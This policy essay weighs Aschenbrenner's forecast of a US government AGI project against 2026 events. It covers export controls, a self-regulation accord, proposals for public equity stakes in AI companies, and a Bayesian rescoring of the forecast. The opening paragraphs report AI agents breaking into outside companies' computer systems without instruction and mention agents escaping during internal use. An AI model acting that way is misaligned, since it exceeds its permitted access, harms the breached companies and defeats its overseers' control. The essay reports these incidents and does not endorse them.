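The danger changed during the summer, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside companies' computer systems without being told to. Stanciuc notes that the framework was finished only weeks after such breaches, and CBS News called one incident, which Anthropic disclosed, the fourth of its kind. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

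Control over releases is a poor defence against this, because an agent can escape while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from the companies had "proven insufficient". In a statement from the institute, he called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and better information about how companies use models internally.

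Trump chose self-regulation. On the day of the Times report he hosted the heads of the industry at the White House, where six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord is one page long. The Chinese state broadcaster's site, 央广网, in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), sets out its four layers of control:

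- Each company monitors its models and has internal controls to stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team keeps those controls working and fixes problems.
- Independent outside reviewers assess how well the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board makes sure that it fixes every problem found.

The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and to meet regularly to work on common standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes no penalties. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

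None of the four layers is a government body. The Commerce Department had shut down a model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. Three months later, after agents had hacked real companies, Trump asked the industry to police itself. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's theory, in which each new scare pushes the state towards taking charge. It suggests that the June intervention depended at least partly on the people involved and their relationships. However, the accord repealed nothing, and Lutnick could still send another letter.

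### Formal and actual power

The gap between the government's legal power and its practical influence was widest in June and July.

| Step | What the government could legally require | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Nothing specific to AI models | Anthropic limited access by its own choice |
| CAISI agreements, May | Nothing beyond what companies had agreed to | Officials could test more models before release |
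| Trump's order, June | Nothing from developers | Companies promised to cooperate |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls, June | A licence for foreign users, on a doubtful legal basis | Both models went offline for everyone |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Nothing | OpenAI delayed its public launch by 13 days and gave early access only to cleared customers |
| Testing framework, August | Nothing, as far as anyone has disclosed | Effect unclear |
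| White House accord, September | Nothing | Companies agreed to supervise themselves |

Private shareholders still owned the developers throughout, and investors and customers still paid for the work. Officials discussed taking shares in AI companies during the same weeks, but the export controls gave the government no stake in Anthropic. The government also did not choose what either company trained. It came closest to affecting research with the rule on foreign employees, which barred some of Anthropic's staff from its newest models for two weeks. If Lutnick had kept the rule, it could have slowed the company's research considerably.

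None of this was a government-led project by the forecasting workshop's definition, since officials did not start or stop the development of a model. The Manifold question on whether the government would "functionally seize control" of Anthropic uses a looser definition, which counts federal power to override the company's leadership on deployment. Lutnick exercised something very like that power for 19 days, so there was a respectable argument for "yes", even though Amodei continued to run the company.

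The events also support part of Aschenbrenner's account of the mood in Washington. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan. But the government treated the models much more like a faulty product, pulling one from the market until the manufacturer fixed it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

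By late November, some of the pressure for limits was coming from the industry. On 23 November, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model.

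A week later Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wanted the limits because they thought people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even one perfectly aligned with human values (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

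Perplexity would be an imperfect basis for such limits because it misses some of what makes a model capable. For example, training on hacking tasks can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

The proposal goes further than anything the government did in 2026. Lutnick and the White House delayed finished models, whereas a limit on capability would restrict what companies may build, including models they never release. Under the proposal, the companies would set the limits themselves. But each would gain from secretly exceeding a limit while its rivals waited, and none can inspect the others' unreleased models. They would need an outside party to check compliance, with access to everyone's training results. If the companies asked the federal government to do that job, it would gain a power over research that it did not impose on them in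 June.

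## Proposals for government ownership stakes

The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without owning any shares in the company. A week earlier, Trump had suggested that the public might become part-owner of the leading AI companies, and by July OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of its shares. Shares could give the government a great deal of control over a developer or almost none, depending on the rights attached to them.

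### Income, votes and vetoes

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any profit the company pays out and to a vote in electing the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Companies can also issue non-voting shares, which let a government make money when the company does well but give it no formal say in how managers run it. If a government holds most of the votes, it can replace the directors and, through them, decide what the company researches and releases. A *golden share*, which may pay nothing, lets its holder veto a few listed decisions, such as closing a factory, but not order managers to do anything new.

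Trump's administration had taken ownership stakes in other industries before it considered them for AI. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, paying about $8.9 billion for new shares at $20.47 each. The Biden administration had awarded Intel billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act, much of it still unpaid, and Trump's officials turned the grants into the share purchase. Patterson and Mallaby point out in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that the officials did not need a new appropriation from Congress because the money came from the existing grant programme.

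The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its votes give it little power. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and others to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a New York Times story that Mallaby recounts. Mallaby wrote that Intel's share price had risen almost 400% since the deal. The government's gain is unrealized, and a large sale of its shares would probably push the price down.

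The US Steel deal of June 2025 gave the government a veto over some company decisions but no income. Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company on condition that the US government received a golden share. US Steel now needs the president's consent for decisions that include moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing its name and shifting production abroad. That September, after the administration objected, the company dropped a plan to stop supplying steel to a plant in Illinois.

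In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The deal gave the government no shares, votes or veto in either company. Its legal basis is doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The deal also gives officials a financial reason to approve sales that they might otherwise block on security grounds. Government shares in an AI developer could create the same conflict of interest.

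By the summer of 2026, Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced federal stakes worth $26.7 billion, in industries such as minerals, chips and quantum computing. No single law authorises them. A lawsuit over the Intel stake argues that only Congress can make the government part-owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set rules for such investments, and Patterson thinks this would retroactively give the existing stakes legal cover.

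### From a wealth fund to a 5% gift

Sam Altman first pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025. OpenAI published a version of the idea in April 2026, in a policy paper that proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would invest on behalf of all citizens, including those who own no shares, and could pay them the returns directly. It was unclear how much equity each company would give, though industry sources guessed between 1% and 5%, according to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (Nolan, 2026).

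On 5 June, Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces" of the companies "could be given to the American public", making the public their partner. He said he had spoken to all of the companies and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He did not mention a percentage or voting rights. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the remarks had surprised the company and that it was not discussing a stake with the administration.

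Trump's cabinet had not agreed on where to put the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026).

OpenAI's talks about giving the US government a 5% stake became public on 2 July, days after the company delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman proposed that every leading American developer give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. No other developer had indicated that it would join.

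By December 2026 neither side had announced an agreement. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its stock market listing until 2027 so it could make the gift while it was private. Anthropic went public in November. If it gave the government new shares, it would dilute the holdings of outside shareholders, who might sue.

### Sanders's bill for half of every company

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants a much larger, compulsory stake. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make companies pay a tax in new shares until the Treasury holds 50% of each class. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, so someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

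The tax would apply to any company with annual receipts of more than $200 million from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. This covers far more than the frontier developers, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies the tax would reach. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

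A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint representatives to every company's board. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their board representatives could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

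With exactly half the votes, the government would fall just short of a majority and could lose if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice, it would usually win votes at a company with many scattered shareholders, and it could always block a proposal that needed a majority. Special founder shares would not prevent the government from gaining half the votes, because the tax applies to each class of shares separately. At Anthropic, for example, the government would receive a copy of the founders' powerful share.

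The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. If investors put $10 billion into a company in return for new shares, the government would get an equal number free and would own $5 billion of the added value, at the expense of the existing private owners. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March funding round (OpenAI, 2026), of which the government's half would be $61 billion. Raising money would become much more expensive for developers that depend on outside investment.

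Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not passed by December 2026 and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Sanders could reintroduce it in the new Democratic Congress, but it would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What the stakes would yield

OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from its employees in August at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in March, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The table applies each proposal to OpenAI alone at that valuation. The amounts per person assume 340 million Americans, and the yearly figures assume the fund pays out 5% of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill.

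| | OpenAI's wealth fund, April | Trump's partnership, June | OpenAI's reported offer, July | Sanders's bill, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Unclear; industry estimates of 1% to 5% | No figure given | 5% | 50% |
| Votes | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, with board seats |
| Voluntary for companies? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal step | Probably an act of Congress | Probably an act of Congress | Possibly an act of Congress | An act of Congress |
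| Status, December 2026 | No fund created | No agreement announced | No agreement announced | Not enacted |
| Value of the OpenAI stake | $8.5 billion to $42.6 billion | Cannot be calculated | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Value per American | $25 to $125 | Cannot be calculated | $125 | About $1,250 |
| Yearly payout per American | $1.25 to $6.25 | Cannot be calculated | $6.25 | About $63 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than all 30 stakes in Hillman's count combined, yet it would pay each American less per year than the price of a cinema ticket. By contrast, Mallaby calculated that 5% of the 12 biggest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, would give each citizen under 18 a one-time sum of just under $20,000.

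Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. At those valuations, a 5% annual payout would provide $350 billion, enough to cover the payments. A half stake in OpenAI would make up about 6% of the fund, so most of the value would have to come from other companies.

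The tax might lower these valuations, though, because investors would pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. *Reason* also says the bill would probably reduce the companies' worth.

Paying the dividend in cash would be harder still. Under the bill, payouts will not require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. To pay the government $21.3 billion a year, OpenAI would have to pay its other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $42.6 billion. That would take most of its annual revenue, and its internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The commission could sell shares instead, but it would lose some of its votes.

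The voluntary 5% stake has the same problem on a smaller scale. Until OpenAI makes enough money to pay dividends, a fund that keeps its shares has nothing to distribute. Alaska's fund was simpler because it received new oil money every year, but it still took six years to make its first payment.

### Who should own the gains

Sanders's moral argument is that companies trained AI on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, so the public should share the wealth. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The US government does not own the novels and songs in a training set. Sanders's argument is a reasonable case for paying the writers and musicians, but a much weaker one for taking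 half of a robot manufacturer.

His other argument is that the public should have the power to slow AI down, and he would use the government's votes to block harmful decisions. Regulation could do some of this without ownership, but directors see a company's plans before it carries them out, and regulators often do not. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that putting representatives with the same goals on every board could lead rival companies to coordinate. The bill forbids such coordination, but the ban would be hard to enforce when the same commission instructs all the representatives.

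Altman also says the public should have a financial stake in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he privately told Sanders he could not support a 50% stake. A small voluntary stake would leave the companies in charge and spread some of the gains to people who own no shares.

A government stake would also be useful to OpenAI. Mallaby thinks Altman wants to show investors that the government supports him and will send the company business, as it did for Intel. Hillman has described such a stake as closer to "political insurance" than industrial policy. He thinks government investment makes sense when an important industry cannot attract enough private money, and OpenAI has no trouble raising it. But Altman first proposed the idea more than a year before the government delayed GPT-5.6, so it is not just a reaction to the summer's events.

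Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that a government that owns part of a developer will want to bail it out with public money if it gets into trouble, according to Quartz. Sanders's bill bars the use of its fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money. The voluntary proposals had not even settled who would manage the fund.

### Who should have the control

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects most to the control that ownership might give the government. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could let officials use AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. He joked that he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives, whom he blamed for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment. Trump spoke in favour of public stakes later the same day.

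Sacks's warning applies well to a state that holds half the votes but poorly to one that only collects dividends. A government can also misuse AI without owning any of it, by buying models or threatening the companies that make them.

The technology policy researcher Adam Thierer rejects even the smaller stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls full ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. He expects both to lead officials to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He would instead address concerns about AI with broad taxes and general regulations.

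A 5% dividend fund falls short of nationalization, since the owners would still direct the company. But Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf support Thierer's worry about favouritism. Intel's competitors have to sell chips to customers who know that the government wants them to buy from Intel. Altman's plan to take the same share from every leading developer would reduce that problem among those companies, but smaller rivals outside the fund would still face it.

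In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies entirely, without compensating their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners. But the Act no longer covers requisition, and the Constitution prohibits seizure without compensation, so his plan would need far more than an executive order.

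Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both compare AI to weapons of mass destruction and conclude that private owners should not control it. But Ackerman also objects that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, and nationalization would give their models to the government that runs it. Ackerman would need to explain how the public, rather than the president and the Pentagon, would control the models.

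Support for public ownership has spread well beyond the left. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon wants to force AI companies to give up half their shares. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, said in June that the "momentum" was with people who want to nationalize the AI laboratories, and that he had been warning other executives for six months. Most supporters are angry about jobs, wealth and the power of a few executives, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the pressure for state control to come mainly from officials worried about China and security.

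### Ownership without direction

A non-voting 5% stake would do more to give the government an interest in the growth of private AI companies than to move those companies towards nationalization. If officials delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but politicians who had promised voters an AI dividend would not want it to shrink. DeHaven points out that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and can prosecute them, and he doubts it could do so neutrally as a part-owner.

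A 5% stake would give the government little influence through voting. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so an ordinary shareholder of that size could not replace them. A golden share with a veto over releases would matter much more, even if it had no monetary value. It would give officials a permanent version of the power they improvised in June, but it would not let them direct research.

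A small stake could also substitute for nationalization by making private ownership more popular. Trump defended his idea partly on those grounds, and OpenAI would probably willingly give up 5% to avoid Sanders's 50%. But a small stake might instead make nationalization more likely, because once Congress had created a fund and accepted the principle of public ownership, a later Congress could demand a larger share with less argument.

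A bailout in a financial crisis could turn a small stake into a controlling one, though perhaps not for long. After rescuing General Motors in 2009, the government owned about 60% of the company, but it sold its last shares in 2013.

Sanders's bill borders on nationalization, because the government would own half of each developer and usually have enough votes to choose its directors. The bill would not by itself create a government AGI project. The commissioners would have a duty to protect workers and public safety, and Sanders wants them to be able to slow AI down, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the government to race China to build it. But if a later Congress wanted such a race, the government would already hold half the votes at every frontier developer, and Congress could start by rewriting the commission's goals.

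## How strongly the record counts against the forecast

By December 2026 no known federal office was directing the development of AGI, and the government owned no frontier developer. This does not prove Aschenbrenner wrong, because his deadline is the end of 2028. How much it counts against his forecast depends on what the government would probably have done by now if a project were coming. People who judged the forecast during 2026 disagreed about that, sometimes within weeks of each other.

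### Rival readings of 2026

In April, Wong and Shroff's Atlantic article *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (2026) suggested that Aschenbrenner "may have been prescient". Their evidence was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and the hacking abilities of Mythos. A person with knowledge of the discussions told them that officials talked more about the Act after Anthropic announced Mythos. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Alex Karp had begun to speak publicly about nationalization. This fits the change of mood that Aschenbrenner expected around 2026 or 2027. But it was a change in what people were saying, and Hegseth never carried out his threat.

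A month later, Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, came close to the opposite conclusion, counting eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight about political economy as falsified. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no alliance of democracies had formed to build AGI, and export controls had loosened. In August Dubach updated the essay as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and called the political verdict "provisional", since some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. The evidence still stopped at 21 May, so Dubach had only changed his mind about what it could prove. Three weeks after that date, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, the event that most favours Aschenbrenner.

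Dubach also explains why a forecaster might predict technology so well and politics so badly. Aschenbrenner tells one vivid story with specific dates instead of giving probabilities. That method works for fairly steady trends, such as spending and computing power, but it works poorly for decisions that depend on elections, staff changes and coalitions.

The explanation is useful because Aschenbrenner's reputation now rests on his forecasts about the technology. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that credits him with foreseeing the scale of AI spending, Chinese spying on AI companies, the troubles of software firms, and models that beat people with doctorates at intellectual tasks, but the list does not include the government project. His investment fund was up 88.5% for the year in late November, despite losing about $35 billion in July. It made its money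 largely by betting on data-centre suppliers. His success is a reason to take his view of the technology seriously, but only a weak reason to trust his predictions of what officials will do.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* took a middle position in June 2026, arguing that formal nationalization was not close but that "soft nationalization" was already under way. On this account, officials first demand to see what the companies are doing, then attach conditions to releases, then draw the companies into classified work. They would seriously consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis came. It also argued that the dispute had moved from who owns the companies to who has authority over their models.

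### A deadline two years away

The simplest defence of the forecast is that its date, 2027–28, has not arrived. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post from June, grades the government project "Open" for that reason. In March, Jamie Harris (2026) judged in *How did Leopold do?* that the government's response was behind what Aschenbrenner predicted, but noted that the date was still ahead. Both authors relied heavily on Claude for their analysis, but the point about the date does not depend on it.

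Evidence can count against a forecast before its deadline passes. If a builder promises a house by Christmas and has not laid the foundations by October, the buyer has some reason to doubt the promise. How strong that reason is depends on how long houses take to build.

Aschenbrenner's dates for the start of a project, "late 26/27/28", are nearly all still in the future, so he would expect to have seen no project yet. Suppose instead that a project is certain to start between June 2024, when he published, and the end of 2028, and that every month is equally likely. About 30 of the 55 months have passed, so the chance of having seen no project yet would be roughly 45%. By the end of 2027 it would fall to 22%.

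Someone who thinks a project needs long preparation will count the record against the forecast sooner. Officials would have to negotiate contracts, get security clearances for hundreds of researchers and find the money. The 2028 fiscal year begins on 1 October 2027, so money from the ordinary budget would normally require a request to Congress in the first half of 2027. No such preparation was publicly visible in December 2026.

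Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as it did over Covid. The project also might not need much public money. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop where one participant pointed out that a consortium of laboratories may need only coordination from the government. The private building boom makes this more plausible, since the companies have already paid for the machines. The absence of trillions in public funding is therefore weaker evidence against a project than Dubach's list implies.

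### Capability rose, so the forecast got a test

Aschenbrenner expects officials to act because AI becomes visibly powerful. If progress had stalled in 2024, we would learn almost nothing from the lack of a government project about how governments respond to AGI. In August 2024, Kannegieter expected something like such a stall, because models could not reason and nobody knew how to stop them from fabricating.

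AI technology has stayed much closer to Aschenbrenner's schedule than the government has. When he wrote, the best model he cited scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. By May 2026, the top score in Dubach's essay was 94.3%, and other models had become good enough at hacking to worry the Treasury. The lack of a government project therefore counts more strongly against Aschenbrenner's theory of how the government would act than it would have if progress had been slow.

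His defenders can answer that test scores do not frighten politicians. *Infinite Potential*, from the think tank RAND, describes an exercise, run six times, that gave participants a more extreme situation. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that it had reached AGI and asked for direct government support. As far as is publicly known, Washington has not yet faced either event, so its behaviour in 2026 does not fully show how it would respond.

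Some of the workshop's participants doubted that AI that could speed up research tenfold would get the government's attention. They thought officials might care more about later systems, closer to superintelligence.

This defence makes the forecast harder to test because it replaces a dated claim, that a government project will exist by 2028, with a conditional one, that the government will take charge if AGI arrives. The conditional claim may well be true, but the lack of a government project in 2028 would refute it only if AGI had already arrived. Aschenbrenner made both claims, and he should not get credit for the date if only the conditional one turns out to be true.

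Capability also may not lead to a project in the way Aschenbrenner describes. He thinks the government must lock down the laboratories to stop China from stealing their work. Dubach argues that Chinese companies caught up mainly by reading papers and reverse engineering, which better security would not prevent. The *Two-Year Scorecard* puts the best open models three to six months behind the frontier and concludes that the security case for a project is weaker than Aschenbrenner thought. A commenter on the post replied that a lead of a few months could still drive an arms race. The objection is fair, since Aschenbrenner himself thinks a few months could decide a conflict. Still, officials have less reason to take over the laboratories if doing so would only briefly delay China's access to the technology.

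Dubach compares the whole argument to an electrical circuit in series, in which one failed component stops the current. The project depends on rapid progress, decisive military stakes, and AI that people can control. If each condition were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only 51%. The comparison is too strict as a forecast. A government project would be more reckless if AI turned out to be hard to control, but a government might still pursue one. A financial collapse or public anger about jobs could also lead to federal control without any of Aschenbrenner's conditions.

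### Alarms and lesser measures

Several AI developments alarmed the government in 2026, but it did not start a national AI project. It responded to Mythos with voluntary testing, to the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards with 19 days of export controls, and to the break-ins by AI agents with a one-page promise of self-regulation.

This is better evidence against the forecast than a quiet year would have been, because Aschenbrenner predicts that alarm will push the state to take charge, and there was alarm in 2026. The government also responded most mildly after the break-ins, when the harm was most real.

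Aschenbrenner could argue that the US government was also slow to pursue the atomic bomb. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored the British report for months. The full effort began that December. An observer in November 1941 would have seen a government that had heard the warnings and done very little. The AI scares of 2026 were also weak versions of the shock he has in mind, because they caused no mass casualties.

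But the atomic bomb is an unusual case. Electricity, steel and computers all became essential to armed forces, and the government mostly bought them from private firms. The bomb had no civilian customers, so nobody but the government would have paid for it. Frontier AI has a vast civilian market, and the government is a small customer. Forecasters who study only the Manhattan Project will overestimate how often a military technology leads to a state takeover.

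It is less clear whether milder measures lead to stronger ones. The Cairo Review treats them as stages, each making the next easier. *Soft Nationalization*, an earlier essay on how Washington might control the laboratories, argues that the government can meet its security needs in nearly all scenarios by combining milder powers, and would nationalize a company only as a last resort. If that argument is right, the interventions of 2026 could make a government project less likely, because officials who can pause a release with a letter have less need to run the laboratory.

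The Cairo Review named four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major training run or release that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was an early example of a model crossing a threshold. The military has become more dependent on the AI industry as a whole, but not on a single company, since the Pentagon was able to replace Claude with other models. The Review also expected the confusion over Fable 5 to increase pressure for new government powers. It did in Congress, where senators discussed a bill to block unsafe models, but the White House moved away from such powers in September. The record since June therefore gives some support to both theories.

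### Reversals within weeks

The administration changed course so often in 2026 that its current policy was a poor guide to the next month's. Trump cancelled the signing of a testing order in May and signed a weaker one in June. Ten days later Lutnick imposed controls that went well beyond it, then withdrew them before the end of the month. All of this happened less than a year after the Action Plan, which had left releases up to developers.

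Even people who follow policy closely can misjudge how stable it is. Three of the workshop's participants thought the political climate did not support legally compelling an AI company and that this was unlikely to change. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with legal compulsion.

This instability weakens the evidence on both sides, though it also makes a sudden move towards a government project easier to imagine. If the Action Plan is weak evidence about 2028 because officials soon departed from it, then the Fable 5 controls are weak evidence too, because they lasted 19 days. Instability is a reason to move back towards whatever estimate one held before 2026, but not to go above it.

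Some decisions are much harder to reverse than others. Lutnick could impose the controls with one letter and lift them with another. Officials would need the cooperation of companies that raise their own money and rent machines from other private firms to direct a merged national effort. Investors have spent two years building Stargate's data centres and others like them under long leases, and these will remain after the political mood next changes.

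### One president until January 2029

Most of the record reflects the choices of one president. Dubach suggests that a different administration could change course, which is true of AI policy in general but does not help the forecast much. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, 20 days after Aschenbrenner's window closes, so whoever wins the 2028 presidential election will take office too late to start a project by the end of 2028. The workshop's participants named that election as a source of uncertainty, which it was for their question because it ran to 2035.

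In 2024 Biden also left AI development to private companies, although he required them to report more than Trump did. The two presidents agreed on very little, so private-led AI looks less like one man's preference.

Congress will change sooner, because Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings, demand documents and decide which spending bills reach the floor, which should at least make a large project harder to keep secret. They can also write bills on model releases, but those will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

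The congressional election has made new federal rules more likely, but it could raise or lower the chance of a national project. Democratic support might help to pass a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary halt a training run. Some Democrats would also welcome public ownership. But a government AGI project before 2029 would be Trump's, run by officials he chose, and many Democrats would hesitate to pay for it. They might even bar agencies from spending money on it.

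The president's advisers may matter more than the midterm elections. After leaving the government, David Sacks helped turn a draft with mandatory tests into a voluntary process. A few changes in whom Trump listens to could alter policy faster than the elections did, and nobody can predict such changes two years ahead.

### What would count as the project

Any of these arguments can lead to a different answer if the meaning of "project" changes partway through. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the boundary between regulation and nationalization will become "hazy". If every increase in federal influence counts as soft nationalization, almost any future will confirm the prediction.

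Forecasts of nationalization depend heavily on how the question is worded. On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), three forecasters gave a 75% chance to "soft nationalization" of any frontier company. On the site's other question, about federal control before 2029, 82 forecasters gave 20%. Three people are too few to trust, but the extra year is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

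A definition of nationalization loose enough to include a reporting duty would also make the forecast true before Aschenbrenner wrote it. The Cairo Review counts the reporting duty Biden imposed as a step on the path of soft nationalization, and that duty was already in place when *Situational Awareness* came out.

Insisting on federal ownership would be the opposite mistake. The scorecard grades whether the government launches a "formal" AGI project, but Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of" project and said explicitly that it might work through contractors or a joint venture. This was part of his original forecast, so critics can't dismiss it as a later excuse.

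The scorecard sensibly judges such cases by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, not by "the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". That reader would have expected the government to be in charge of the work, whoever employed the researchers. A contract that let a federal office start and stop the training of the leading model would have met that expectation, but a 19-day ban on foreign users or a 5% gift of shares would not. The scorecard lists in advance what would change several of its other verdicts but gives no such test for the government project, so people will probably still be arguing about this prediction in 2029.

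### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine an initial estimate with new evidence:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a project is coming by 2028, divided by the probability of the same evidence if no project is coming by then.

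The workshop's 34% can serve as an illustrative prior, though it covered the years to 2035 and was not a forecast for 2028. A 34% chance is odds of 0.34 to 0.66, or about 0.52.

No project was visible by late 2026. Suppose the probability of seeing none by then is 0.8 if a project is coming by 2028, because it would probably start late, and 0.98 if none is coming. The remaining 2% allows for a project that officials started and then dropped, or for observers who mistook something else for a project. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.98, or about 0.82. Multiplying the odds of 0.52 by 0.82 gives about 0.42, so the lack of a visible project lowers the probability only slightly, from about 34% to 30%.

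Someone who expects long, visible preparation might use 0.3 instead of 0.8. The ratio is then about 0.31, and the 34% falls to 14%.

The federal interventions of 2026 are further evidence. If they were twice as likely to happen with a project coming as without one, they double the odds of a project. But if they are a substitute for a project, they might be only half as likely with one coming, which would halve the odds.

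| Chance of no visible project by now, if one is coming by 2028 | 34% becomes | If the interventions double the odds | If the interventions halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (late start) | 30% | 46% | 17% |
| 0.45 (every month equally likely) | 19% | 32% | 11% |
| 0.3 (long, visible preparation) | 14% | 24% | 7% |

Every cell uses the same events and the same prior, so the spread in results, from 7% to 46%, comes from the assumptions. With a late start and interventions that double the odds, the record as a whole even raises the probability of a project above 34%.

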